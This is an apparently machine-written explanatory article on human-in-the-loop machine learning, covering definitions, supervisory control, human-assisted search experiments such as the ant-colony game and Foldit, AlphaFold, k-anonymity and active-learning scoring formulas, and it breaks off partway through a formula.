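# Human-in-the-loop machine learning: when a person is needed and what form the involvement can take

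## What it means to put a person in the loop

In human-in-the-loop machine learning, a person's input is part of how a computer system learns or makes decisions. A radiologist who marks tumours on scans so that software can learn to find them is in the loop. So are an email user who clicks "spam" and a bank employee who makes the final decision on a loan application that a program has scored as too risky.

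Those jobs have little in common, but current definitions cover them all. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes an approach in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, checking output, making decisions or labelling data. That description fits both someone who labels ten thousand images and never sees the finished product, and someone who had no part in the training but approves the finished product's actions one at a time. Telling the jobs apart requires terms from both machine learning and control engineering, where the phrase "in the loop" was already in use by 1965.

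### Training, use and labels

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. A machine-learning program replaces many of those rules with adjustable numbers, which an algorithm sets by working through examples. This phase is called training, and it produces a model. The model then produces outputs for new cases, usually with its numbers fixed.

Suppose a hospital has 5,000 brain scans in its archive, and its doctors want software to flag the ones that probably show a tumour. The algorithm receives scan number $i$ as a list of numbers, $\mathbf{x}_i$, which might be the brightness of every pixel or a few dozen measurements of shape and texture. A radiologist has to supply the label, $y_i$, which is the answer attached to the scan, either "tumour" or "no tumour".

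If radiologists label the whole archive, the algorithm has a set of pairs, $\mathcal{D}=\{(\mathbf{x}_i,y_i)\}$, and can do supervised learning. It searches for a rule that reproduces the radiologists' answers $y$ from $\mathbf{x}$. Ideally, the rule will also work on next month's patients.

If nobody labels the data, the algorithm has only the inputs, $\mathcal{D}=\{\mathbf{x}_i\}$. Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in them, often by clustering, which means grouping scans that resemble one another. One group might turn out to hold most of the tumours, but the groups might just as well separate scans made on the hospital's old machine from scans made on its new one. Both patterns are in the data, and without labels the algorithm has no basis for selecting the one the doctors care about.

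Semi-supervised learning uses both labelled and unlabelled data. If radiologists have time to label only 200 of 5,000 scans, the algorithm labels the other 4,800 according to how closely each one resembles the labelled groups.

### Holzinger's four pipelines

*Interactive machine learning for health informatics* (Holzinger, 2016) shows four routes from raw data to result and where the person is involved in each.

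- Pipeline A is unsupervised. Raw scans go in and groups come out. An expert checks the groups at the end and may tune the algorithm's settings, so even this "fully automatic" route involves somebody.
- Pipeline B is supervised. People work at the front, labelling the scans or selecting which measurements the algorithm will use, and an expert again checks the result.
- Pipeline C is semi-supervised. People label part of the data and the algorithm fills in the rest.
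- Pipeline D is interactive. The expert acts while the algorithm is learning, and step by step influences the quantities it computes with, such as the measure of distance between two examples or the cost function (the error score that training tries to make small).

In the first three pipelines, the person prepares the data, waits, and then inspects the output. D also lets the person influence the process while it is running. The expert's next input depends on what the algorithm has produced so far, and the algorithm's next step depends on that input.

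Distance is a good place to see the difference, because clustering depends on it. Holzinger gives a standard formula for the dissimilarity of two items:

$$d(i,j)=\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n}|X_{ik}-X_{jk}|^{r}\right)^{1/r}$$

For the hospital, $X_{ik}$ is the value of measurement $k$ on scan $i$, and $n$ is the number of measurements. The setting $r$ determines the type of distance. Setting $r=2$ gives straight-line distance, and $r=1$ adds up the differences. Every measurement counts equally, so if the old scanner affects forty measurements and a tumour affects only three, the scans will probably be grouped by scanner rather than by tumour.

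A radiologist would notice this as soon as she looked at the groups. Under pipeline A she can reject the result and ask a programmer to run everything again with other settings. Under pipeline D the algorithm learns from her objection, and she doesn't have to change the formula. Holzinger describes one such method, by Awasthi and colleagues, in which the user looks at a first clustering and asks the algorithm to split a group or merge two. The algorithm makes a local change that fits the request and presents the new grouping, and they repeat this until the user is satisfied.

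Holzinger calls the opposite of pipeline D automatic machine learning, and he includes A, B and C in it. B counts as automatic even though radiologists may have spent months on the labels, because "automatic" means that learning runs without human intervention once the data are in place.

His paper defines interactive machine learning in two slightly different ways. In the abstract, it covers algorithms that interact with agents and use the interactions to improve how they learn, where the agents "can also be human". In the body, the algorithms interact with both computational and human agents. A program that consults only other programs would fit the first definition but not the second, if the second is taken literally. Most people who use the term mean learning in which people influence the algorithm repeatedly during training, not only before or after it.

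### Narrower and wider uses

Holzinger's test concerns the stage at which the person acts. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) add a requirement about pace. They describe updates in interactive machine learning as rapid (the model changes immediately after the input), focused (only one aspect of it changes) and incremental (the change is small). Within research on human–computer interaction, they trace the term "interactive machine learning" to a 2003 paper by Fails and Olsen. Users of the paper's Crayons system brushed over parts of a picture to mark them as foreground or background. After each stroke, the system divided the whole picture again, and users went straight to the places where it was wrong.

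The requirement about pace changes what counts as interactive. Amershi and colleagues retell the case of a team that was clustering protein structures for biochemists. The team would bring a clustering to a meeting, where the biochemists would object that two proteins belonged together or that a cluster was too small. The team would then adjust the settings and call another meeting. The experts shaped the result in every round, so the process looks at least partly interactive by Holzinger's test. Amershi and colleagues consider it the traditional workflow, which became interactive only when the team wrote algorithms that let people try many clusterings in a single sitting.

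Under a broad definition, the person in the loop needs no expertise. Shoppers and film viewers count when they like or dislike a recommendation.

"Human-in-the-loop" is a broader term than "interactive", although Holzinger treats the two as nearly the same. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, counts workers who label training images as a simple case of human-in-the-loop machine learning, so the term covers all of pipeline B. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021) uses the term similarly broadly, covering data processing, interventions in training, and the design of human-in-the-loop arrangements that are independent of the particular system.

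*Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) classifies approaches by who controls the learning process. In active learning, the system keeps control and chooses which unlabelled example a person should label next. In machine teaching, control passes to the expert, who acts as a teacher and guides the model towards specific knowledge.

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, look instead at who controls the final decision, and conclude that many systems are mislabelled. In their example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee pain, and software warns her about the diabetes. She may reply that the pain is acute and keep the prescription, or she may change it. They call this "AI-in-the-loop" because she makes the decision and would be treating the patient with or without the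 software. They keep "human-in-the-loop" for systems such as a video recommender, which takes corrections from people but makes the choice itself. This distinction affects how a system should be evaluated. The model's accuracy is a reasonable test of the recommender, but it leaves out most of what matters in the physician's case, because she might ignore good warnings or follow bad ones.

*Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (2026) uses "human-in-the-loop" in the broadest sense, for any systematic use of human judgement in building and running an AI application, provided that people have explicit roles, authority to decide and points at which they can intervene. The definition does not require the model to learn from them.

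### The older meaning: supervisory control

A control loop repeatedly measures something and acts on the result. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and compares it with a target, the boiler switches on or off, the room warms or cools, and the thermostat measures again. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds the phrase "in the loop" in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA. Pedelty divided control systems roughly into closed loops without a human and systems with one.

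Engineers came to study one version of this under the name supervisory control. In Thomas Sheridan's definition, which Rahwan quotes, one or more operators program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop by acting on the physical process through motors, valves or other effectors. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains the name by analogy with an office, where a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy also allow a looser sense of the term, in which the computer translates commands into detailed actions, or condenses data for display, without itself responding to immediate feedback.

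They break the supervisor's work into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. The supervisor alternates quickly between monitoring and small adjustments, gives new instructions after an intervention less often, and applies the lessons to planning only over the long run. The human is the learner in this cycle, whereas the algorithm is the learner in Holzinger's pipeline D, and much of the confusion around the phrase "human in the loop" comes from treating the two as the same.

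Mitchell and colleagues think the user of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks of many steps with little direction, now combines these roles. The user has to prevent harm, as in aviation, and authorise serious actions, as in debates about autonomous weapons. As in machine learning, everything the user does may also become training material.

### In, on and out of the loop

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe how closely a person is involved in a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines them for robotic weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both while an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both with no human input. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) applies the terms to AI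 agents. A person in the loop approves every consequential action before it runs, while a person on the loop watches alerts or a dashboard and steps in on exceptions. With the person out of the loop, the agent works alone with occasional guidance. Of the publicly available agent set-ups studied in that paper, 36% included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive or financial, touched live systems or had external effects.

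In practice, if the person does nothing, the action waits when they are "in" the loop but goes ahead when they are "on" it.

The time available to intervene is therefore crucial, but the labels don't account for it. Human Rights Watch cites the military analyst Peter Singer, who says the operator of a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells has about half a second to veto the machine's choice. Human Rights Watch therefore counts weapons with very limited supervision as effectively out of the loop, even when a human is nominally on it.

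The labels also depend on what the loop includes. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The person who steers and sets the cruise control is in the loop if it covers all of driving, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance, because there they just watch the system work. Similarly, if radiologists at the invented hospital read only the scans that the software flags, they are in the loop for those patients and out of it for everybody else.

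### Improving a system and regulating it

Rahwan separates two purposes for putting a person in the loop. The first is to improve the system by making it more accurate or quicker to learn. The second is to regulate it, which involves two functions. The person can spot and correct misbehaviour. For example, if a credit-scoring program rejects an adult because of a typing error in the age field, a human might notice the mistake from the applicant's photograph. The person can also be held accountable when things go wrong, as with a drone's operator or the programmers of a driverless car. For algorithms that affect a whole population, Rahwan wants society, rather than a single operator, to settle the goals, and calls this "society-in-the-loop".

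Improvement in a system is not evidence that anyone is regulating it. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) accept that interactive machine learning contains a real loop, since feedback changes the model, but they point out that nobody designed such loops for oversight and that deployed decision systems mostly use models whose training is over. The radiologists who labelled the hospital's archive did nothing to catch a wrong output two years later. A radiologist who corrects an output protects that patient, but the model can repeat the mistake unless the hospital uses her correction in further training.

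The kind of input matters as well as its purpose. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2021) identifies the type of interaction as a design choice that affects how efficiently and how well a system learns. A person can contribute at no fewer than six places in the loop, and one radiologist may contribute at several of them in the same week.

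| Place | What the person supplies | How often | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | The answer for one example, such as "tumour" on a scan | Once per example, usually before training; in active learning, each time the algorithm sends a query | Improving |
| Correcting | A repair to an output, such as a redrawn tumour outline or a request to split a group | After each output the person reviews, often in many short rounds | Improving; also regulating, if the repair changes what happens to a patient |
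| Comparing | A choice between options, with no need to put a number on either | Repeatedly, until the algorithm can predict the person's preferences well enough | Improving |
| Deciding referred cases | A decision on a case that the system passes on | Whenever the referral rule applies, which may be hourly or almost never | Regulating |
| Supervising | Attention, and occasionally an override or a stop | Watching throughout use, with interventions only now and then | Regulating |
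| Setting goals | What the system should aim at, and which errors are worse than others | Before design begins, then at long intervals | Regulating |

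## Deciding whether a person is needed

Each job in that table takes up somebody's time, and in a hospital that somebody is usually a specialist with patients waiting. Holzinger gives several reasons for spending the time. There may be too few cases for an algorithm to learn from. Experts may know things they can't write down as rules. The data may leave out context that a person would notice. And there may be too many possible solutions for a computer to go through. (A hospital may also want someone to answer for the outcome, which is a separate purpose.)

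These arguments were plausible in 2016, although Holzinger found little quantitative evidence that interactive machine learning was effective, and almost none on how the interaction improves an algorithm. He thought this was partly because the experiments are hard to repeat, since researchers can copy data and algorithms but not people. Ten years later, some of his arguments have held up much better than others.

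### Few cases, unwritten rules and missing context

Holzinger's example of a disease with too few cases is CADASIL, an inherited disease of the brain's small blood vessels that causes strokes. He puts its prevalence at 5 in 100,000, so a hospital that serves half a million people would have about 25 patients with it among thousands of others. An algorithm trained from scratch is unlikely to learn to recognise the disease from 25 examples, whereas a neurologist may recognise it after seeing far fewer.

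She can do that because she already knows anatomy and has seen other kinds of stroke, and she applies that knowledge to the new disease. Holzinger calls this ability transfer learning. The small-data argument therefore depends on the person having relevant background knowledge that the algorithm lacks. That was a fairly safe assumption in 2016, but it is much less safe now that many models also come with background knowledge.

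Doctors can often diagnose reliably without being able to explain how. This is a reason to collect their diagnoses, which ordinary supervised learning already does. *A glass-box interactive machine learning approach for solving NP-hard problems* (2017) describes a skin-lesion classifier by Esteva and colleagues that learned from 129,450 clinical images and their disease labels. It performed on a par with 21 dermatologists, and nobody had to write down a rule for recognising a melanoma. Unwritten expertise is therefore a reason to involve people before training, and becomes a reason to involve them during training only if there are too few labels to convey what they know.

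Missing context is harder to make up for. Holzinger gives the example of patient admission, where staff take in the whole situation at a glance. A nurse might see that a man is grey and sweating when his record contains only a heart rate and a date of birth. A model can't learn from facts that are missing from its records, however many records it trains on. If the same fact keeps turning out to matter, the hospital can add a field for it to the admission form instead of asking a person each time.

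Holzinger also counts time pressure in favour of involving people. Doctors in emergency medicine and intensive care need results within about five minutes, while classic supervised learning needs large data sets and long processing. But most of that processing happens during training. A trained model usually answers in seconds, while an expert has to be free and then study the case. Urgency is more often a reason to leave the person out, or to get their input beforehand.

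### What a hint can do for an NP-hard problem

Holzinger's boldest claim, which is wrong if taken literally, is that an otherwise NP-hard problem with an enormous number of possible solutions "reduces greatly in complexity" when a person assists the algorithm. The 2017 paper similarly describes doctors helping to solve problems that would otherwise remain NP-hard.

The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits each city on a list once and returns to the start, given the distances between the cities. With $n$ cities there are $(n-1)!$ possible tours, counting the two directions separately. Ten cities give 362,880 tours, and twenty give about $1.2\times10^{17}$.

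Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which an algorithm can check a proposed "yes" solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is slow. "Is there a tour shorter than 1,000 km?" is in NP, because anyone can add up the length of a proposed tour. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, in which case no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody had proved that they differ by late November 2026 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*).

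NP-hardness is therefore a property of a whole problem, including its hardest instances, whereas a hint applies to one instance. Suppose a person looks at a map of twenty cities and correctly says that the best tour goes directly between Graz and Vienna. This rules out roughly nine tenths of the tours and leaves $2\times18!$, or about $1.3\times10^{16}$. The hint is useful, but with thirty cities it would leave about $6\times10^{29}$. Good solvers don't list every tour, but the running time of every known exact method still grows explosively on the worst maps.

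Unless P equals NP, advice that lets a program find the best tour in polynomial time must be longer than $c\log_2 n$ bits on the worst maps, for any constant $c$. If $c\log_2 n$ bits were always enough, the program could try all $n^c$ possible pieces of advice, stop each attempt at the time limit, and keep the shortest tour it found. This would take polynomial time and need no person, so P would equal NP. Long enough advice exists, since the best tour is itself a piece of advice, but a person who can supply that tour has already solved the problem.

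Elsewhere in his paper, Holzinger makes a weaker claim, that human experience can narrow the search and so help produce a solution acceptable to the user. This is possible, but only experiments can show how often it happens. The results also need to be compared with what computers do alone, because NP-hard problems are often manageable in practice. For example, Holzinger, Plass and colleagues (2016), in *Towards interactive Machine Learning (iML)*, cite a tour of about 72,500 km through 24,978 Swedish cities. Software found that tour, and mathematicians have proved that no shorter one exists.

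### The ant-colony experiment

Holzinger's group tested the weaker claim on the travelling salesman problem, using a search method modelled on how ants find short paths to food. Simulated ants each complete a tour and leave "pheromone" on the roads they used, which is simply a number that the program stores for each road. An ant in city $i$ picks its next city $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij}=\frac{\tau_{ij}\,\eta_{ij}^{\beta}}{\sum_{l}\tau_{il}\,\eta_{il}^{\beta}}$$

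Here $\tau_{ij}$ is the pheromone on the road, $\eta_{ij}$ is one divided by its length, and $\beta$ sets how much length matters. The sum covers the cities the ant hasn't visited yet. Roads on short tours gain pheromone, and all pheromone gradually evaporates, so the colony drifts towards good tours without trying every one.

Normally the program runs without outside input. For a 2016 paper, Holzinger and colleagues built an online tool that let a user pause the ants, pick a road and change its pheromone with a slider. The group later turned the idea into a game called Traveling Snakesman, in which the player steers a snake to eat apples, each representing a city, as fast as possible. The program runs five rounds of ants, waits for the snake to reach an apple, and multiplies the pheromone on the road the snake has just taken by five. It repeats this until the apples are gone. Players didn't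 realise they were guiding a search.

Twenty-six students played 95 games on three fixed maps. For each game, the researchers also ran the same kind of solver without a player. The table gives the mean tour lengths in the game's units of distance.

| Map | Ants alone | Ants with a player | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,489,802 | 4,376,091 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 36,281,285 | 35,839,125 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 44,247,654 | 43,233,334 | 2.3% |

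The tours were shorter with players on all three maps, and the differences were statistically significant. They were also large relative to the spread between runs, at roughly 1.1, 0.6 and 1.3 standard deviations. The combination beat the players' own tours too, so the students weren't simply better than the ants. (The researchers also give improvements of 0.139, 0.102 and 0.081, but these are on a scale that they stretched to run from 0 to 1. They don't mean that tours became 14% shorter.)

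The researchers chose to multiply the pheromone by five after trying several values. Doubling it, which they tried first, had no significant effect, and factors larger than five made the results worse. The formula suggests why. If an ant has three equally attractive roads, it takes each with probability 1/3. Doubling the pheromone on one raises its probability to 1/2, and multiplying by five raises it to 5/7. A factor of twenty would raise it to 10/11, so the ants would rarely avoid a road that a player had marked by mistake. But picking the factor that works best and then reporting the results for it tends to exaggerate the benefit. A cleaner test would fix the factor at five in advance and use new maps. The analysis may also somewhat understate the uncertainty, since it covers 39 games on map 1, so at least some of the 26 students count more than once.

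A bigger gap is that no arm of the experiment gave the ants similar hints from a simple program. According to the 2017 paper, when people solve these maps by hand, most of their moves go to the nearest remaining city, which a few lines of code can also do. If such a program had eaten the apples and boosted the same number of roads, it might have shortened the tours just as much, and we would then learn something about pheromone from the experiment but very little about people. The result shows that these players' routes helped this solver by a percent or two, but not that the help had to come from a human.

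The students' task was also quite different from medical work, because it needed no expertise and they could see the whole problem on a flat screen. Holzinger notes that people are excellent at spotting patterns in up to three dimensions, while most biomedical data have many more.

### Protein folding after AlphaFold

For a few years, protein folding was a better case for human help. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the chain. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker recalls that his laboratory ran the calculation on volunteers' home computers, with a screen saver that showed the protein folding. Some volunteers wrote in to say that the computer was doing a poor job and they could do better. The laboratory and a group of computer scientists then built Foldit, an online game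 in which players reshape a badly folded protein.

*Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game* (Cooper, Khatib and colleagues, 2010) compared the game's players with the automatic search of Rosetta, a leading prediction program, on ten proteins whose structures weren't public. Both started from the same models. Players could pull on the chain, attach "rubber bands", freeze some parts and run small automatic optimisations on the rest. They earned more points the lower the protein's energy, as calculated by Rosetta.

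Players did better on five proteins and about equally well on three. On the other two, Rosetta's answer was numerically closer, but both answers were basically wrong. In the most striking case, atoms in the best-scoring player's model were typically 1.4 ångströms from their positions in the true structure, compared with 4.5 for Rosetta's model. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 across.) The starting model had two strands in each other's places. To swap them, a player had to unravel much of the protein, which temporarily made the score worse. Rosetta had tried partial swaps but dropped them because their energy was too high. Players persisted because they could see where the move was leading, although only 8% of them managed it. They did much worse when they started from a completely unfolded chain.

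The players had good ideas about how to search, but the computer calculated the score that determined what counted as a good structure. Any program that searched better, or didn't need to search in the same way, could therefore replace them.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold directly predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino-acid sequence and related sequences from other organisms. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report its results at CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind contest held every two years. AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. It learned mainly from structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment. Around 100,000 unique proteins had known structures at the time, and working out a single one can take months or years. AlphaFold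 therefore still depended on a huge amount of human work, all of which went into producing the labels.

After CASP16, the 2024 round, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called the prediction of single protein domains "nearly solved" in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*. For every target, at least the best models had the right overall fold. At CASP17 in November 2026, the top scores for single proteins went to a system that runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among their outputs, Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 200 million predicted structures. Google DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team, and Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, describes the system as having largely accomplished its intended task.

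Holzinger's argument relied on the NP-hardness of protein threading, the problem of finding the best-scoring way to fit a sequence onto a known structure. Threading is still as hard as ever in the worst case. But AlphaFold only has to make good predictions for the proteins that biologists care about, which have regularities that a network can learn. It doesn't have to find a guaranteed optimum for every conceivable chain. This is probably the best evidence that a problem can be NP-hard without needing a person.

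Foldit players moved on to other work. In Foldit's puzzle *2027* (2021), they designed new proteins and received AlphaFold's prediction of how each design would fold. They also repair old structures. Petrides, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, gave them 58 poor-quality entries from the public protein archive, with the experimental data for each. The researchers then ran an automatic repair program on the original entries and the players' versions. Starting from the players' version gave better overall quality in 43 of the 58 cases. The fit to the experimental data showed no clear trend, with four significant improvements and four significant declines.

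That is a real contribution, with two qualifications. The quality measures and the game's score both reward physically sensible shapes. Some of the winning solutions also came entirely from scripts and automatic tools, which Petrides and colleagues take as a sign that automatic fitting could improve considerably. Someone still had to choose or write those scripts, but that is much less work than folding a protein by hand.

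### What pretraining does to the small-data argument

AlphaFold is also relevant to the case for asking experts when examples are few. Pretraining means training a model on a large, general collection of data before applying it to a narrower task. Esteva and colleagues' skin lesion classifier, for example, was pretrained on 1.28 million everyday photographs. At CASP16, most groups predicted protein structures that were not yet public, using AlphaFold models that Google DeepMind had already trained. The models had no labelled examples of those proteins, but their predictions were usually good. In Holzinger's terms, this was transfer, which he had credited to people.

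The same contest shows the limits of this. Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be higher when many related sequences were available. Viral proteins, which often have few, were among the harder targets. One target was a shortened piece of a bird virus's protein, and the shortening had probably made part of it fold differently. Most groups were misled by what their models had learned from natural proteins and predicted the shape the piece would have had in the full-length protein.

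According to *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*, automatic predictions of RNA and DNA structures had improved but were still worse than human-guided modelling. In earlier contests, automatic entries had on average been worse than the best similar structure already on file, and at CASP16 they were slightly better. The human groups also used automatic tools more than before. A likely reason for the gap is that laboratories have solved far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, so models have less to draw on. If that is right, the human lead could shrink as more RNA structures are solved.

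For a rare disease, the number of patients therefore matters less than it did, and what matters more is how closely the disease resembles something a model has already learned. A model trained on a wide range of brain scans might need only a few scans of patients with CADASIL. This extrapolates from proteins and may not hold for scans, because proteins all obey the same physics, while scans also vary with the machine.

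Pretraining also doesn't reduce the number of cases a hospital needs for testing. Suppose a model correctly flags 23 of the hospital's 25 CADASIL patients. That is 92%, but with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 99%. The hospital can't tell whether the model misses one patient in a hundred or one in four. Narrowing that interval requires more confirmed cases, so the hospital would do better to pool patients with other hospitals than to have its neurologist spend time adjusting the algorithm.

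### Clustering and patient records

Holzinger's other two examples have aged better, because the person in them supplies something besides search.

Subspace clustering is the search for groups that appear in only some of the measurements. Patients might form clear groups on three blood markers but none on the other 47 measurements. With 50 measurements there are $2^{50}-1$ possible selections, about $10^{15}$, even without counting combinations of measurements. Using all 50 at once doesn't solve the problem, because distances between points become more alike as the number of measurements grows, which makes it harder to tell near points from far ones.

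An expert can't see groups in 50 dimensions either, but she knows what the groups are for. In Holzinger's example of a car showroom, a technician might group the cars by engine capacity and a mother of three by storage space. Both groupings are correct, and no amount of computing power will reveal which one to use, because the data about the cars doesn't include the purpose of the grouping. Similarly, a researcher studying drug response and a hospital manager planning beds will want different groups of the same patients.

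This is a sound reason to involve a person, but she doesn't always need to interact with the algorithm while it learns. If the manager already knows that length of stay is what matters, she can say so at the start. Interaction is worthwhile when people recognise a useful grouping only once they see it, and split-and-merge requests suit that situation.

Anonymising patient records is similar. A hospital that shares records for research removes the names, but someone who knows a patient's age and postcode may still be able to find the right row. A table is $k$-anonymous if every row is identical to at least $k-1$ other rows in the columns that could identify a person. The hospital achieves this by making values vaguer or deleting them. In this invented example, $k=2$:

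| Patient | True age | True postcode | Released age | Released postcode | Released diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 8010 | 30–39 | 80xx | Asthma |
| 2 | 37 | 8020 | 30–39 | 80xx | CADASIL |
| 3 | 52 | 8042 | 50–59 | 80xx | Diabetes |
| 4 | 55 | 8045 | 50–59 | 80xx | Diabetes |
| 5 | 58 | 8051 | 50–59 | 80xx | Diabetes |

Researchers receive only the last three columns. The first two patients now look the same apart from their diagnoses, and so do the other three. Finding the version that loses the least information is NP-hard in general, but a program can search for a good one and measure both $k$ and the loss.

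The program is less able to account for what an attacker might already know. Anyone who knows that a 55-year-old neighbour is in the table learns that he has diabetes, because everybody in his group does. Stricter standards such as $l$-diversity, which requires some variety of diagnoses within each group, would prevent this. But they wouldn't necessarily stop a colleague of patient 2 who knows that he doesn't have asthma from working out that he has CADASIL.

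Holzinger argues that a person who knows the local population and clinical setting is best placed to judge what attackers are likely to know. This still seems right, at least for knowledge that isn't written down anywhere, but the judgement must now account for attackers who can have an AI agent search public records for matches. As with the manager's choice of groups, the person can do most of this before the algorithm runs. The hospital needs someone to decide which columns are dangerous and how much detail the researchers can do without, but the algorithm can merge the rows without her.

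### Questions to ask before adding a person

A team that is thinking of adding a person could start with these questions:

- What does the person know that the data leave out, and could a form or an extra measurement capture it?
- Has somebody already trained a model on data close enough to these?
- Could a simple program give the same help?
- Where will the right answers come from, and will there be enough of them for a test?
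- Is there time to ask, and will the person have time to answer properly?

Suppose a hospital wants software to flag possible CADASIL on brain scans. A neurologist would ask whether the patient's parents or siblings had strokes at a young age. A form could record that, but families often remember such things only when somebody asks follow-up questions. It would be sensible to start with a simple program that picks out young stroke patients. A pretrained model may help, but with about 25 local patients the hospital can't be sure how well it works. The disease comes from changes in a single gene, so a genetic test can confirm the diagnosis and supply a reliable label. It develops over years, which leaves time for an appointment. It therefore makes sense for the neurologist to see every patient the software flags and decide whether to order the test, but she has much less reason to steer the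 training.

If an online service receives 1,000 photographs of moles a day, a dermatologist would need nearly 17 hours to read them all at one minute each, and giving each one proper attention would take a large staff. A model trained on existing large collections of labelled skin images can do most of the sorting. A photograph doesn't show whether the mole has changed in the past month, but the service can ask every patient that when they upload it. The dermatologists can then read the photographs that the model handles badly and regularly check a random sample of the moles it classifies as harmless. Those checks are necessary because doctors rarely biopsy a mole that looks harmless, and without a biopsy a missed melanoma may not be discovered until it has spread.

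## Choosing which examples an expert should label

Suppose the hospital with 5,000 archived brain scans needs labels from its radiologists, who have time to label only 200. The simplest method is to pick the 200 at random. In active learning, the algorithm chooses them, favouring scans whose labels seem likely to improve it most.

*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes a program that learned to tell online posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 labels, it was right 81% of the time when it chose which posts to have labeled, and 73% when the posts were chosen at random. Results like this explain the appeal of active learning, but how many labels it saves depends on the method it is compared with. On 3D medical scans, the usual active learning methods beat purely random choice, but they don't reliably beat random choice guided by a little common sense.

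### The active-learning loop

Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, describe a loop that would work roughly like this in the hospital:

1. **Starting set.** A radiologist labels a few scans, often drawn at random. The team sets some of them aside to check the model's accuracy.
2. **Training.** The algorithm trains a first model on the rest.
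3. **Scoring.** The model makes a prediction for every scan in the unlabelled pool, and a formula turns each prediction into a score.
4. **Query.** The scans with the best scores go to the radiologist. The number of scans per round is the query size.
5. **Label.** She labels them, and they move from the pool to the training set.
6. **Retraining.** The algorithm trains a new model on the larger set, and the loop returns to step 3 until the model is good enough or the radiologist's time runs out.

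With a small query size, every choice rests on an up-to-date model, but the computer has to retrain more often.

The algorithm could also generate images for the expert to label. Settles describes how Baum and Lang tried this with handwritten characters. Many of the images were hybrids that no person could recognise, which is a good reason to use only real scans.

### Scoring the pool

The score usually measures how unsure the model is. *Active Learning* (2014), a set of University of Maryland lecture slides, lists three common formulas. In these, $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to label $y$ for scan $x$, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the most probable and second most probable labels.

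- Least confidence selects the scan with the highest $1-P(y_1\mid x)$.
- Margin selects the scan with the lowest $P(y_1\mid x)-P(y_2\mid x)$.
- Predictive entropy selects the scan with the highest $H(x)=-\sum_i P(y_i\mid x)\log_2 P(y_i\mid x)$, which is in bits.

Here are the scores for three scans:

| Predicted probability of a tumour | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
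| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.29 |

All three formulas select the first scan for the radiologist to label. They always give the same ranking when there are only two labels, because each then depends only on how far the probability is from 0.5. The third scan is a poor use of her time, since her answer will probably confirm the prediction. The second is nearly as good a choice as the first, so a small error in the model's probabilities could reverse their order.

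With three labels, the formulas can select different scans. Suppose the model gives one scan a 50% chance of showing a tumour, 50% of a bleed and 0% of being normal, and gives another scan 40%, 30% and 30%. Margin selects the first, while least confidence and entropy select the second. Ko (2016), in *Active Learning*, points out that with many labels, margin leaves out most of the model's prediction.

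A probability of 0.5 can also have two quite different causes. The scan may be so blurred that nobody could be sure what it shows, in which case a label won't help much. Or the model may simply have seen too few scans like it. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) separates these by comparing several versions of the model. If version $m$ of $M$ gives a tumour probability of $p_m$, and $H(p)$ is the entropy for that probability, the score is

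$$\text{BALD}(x)=H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\right)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

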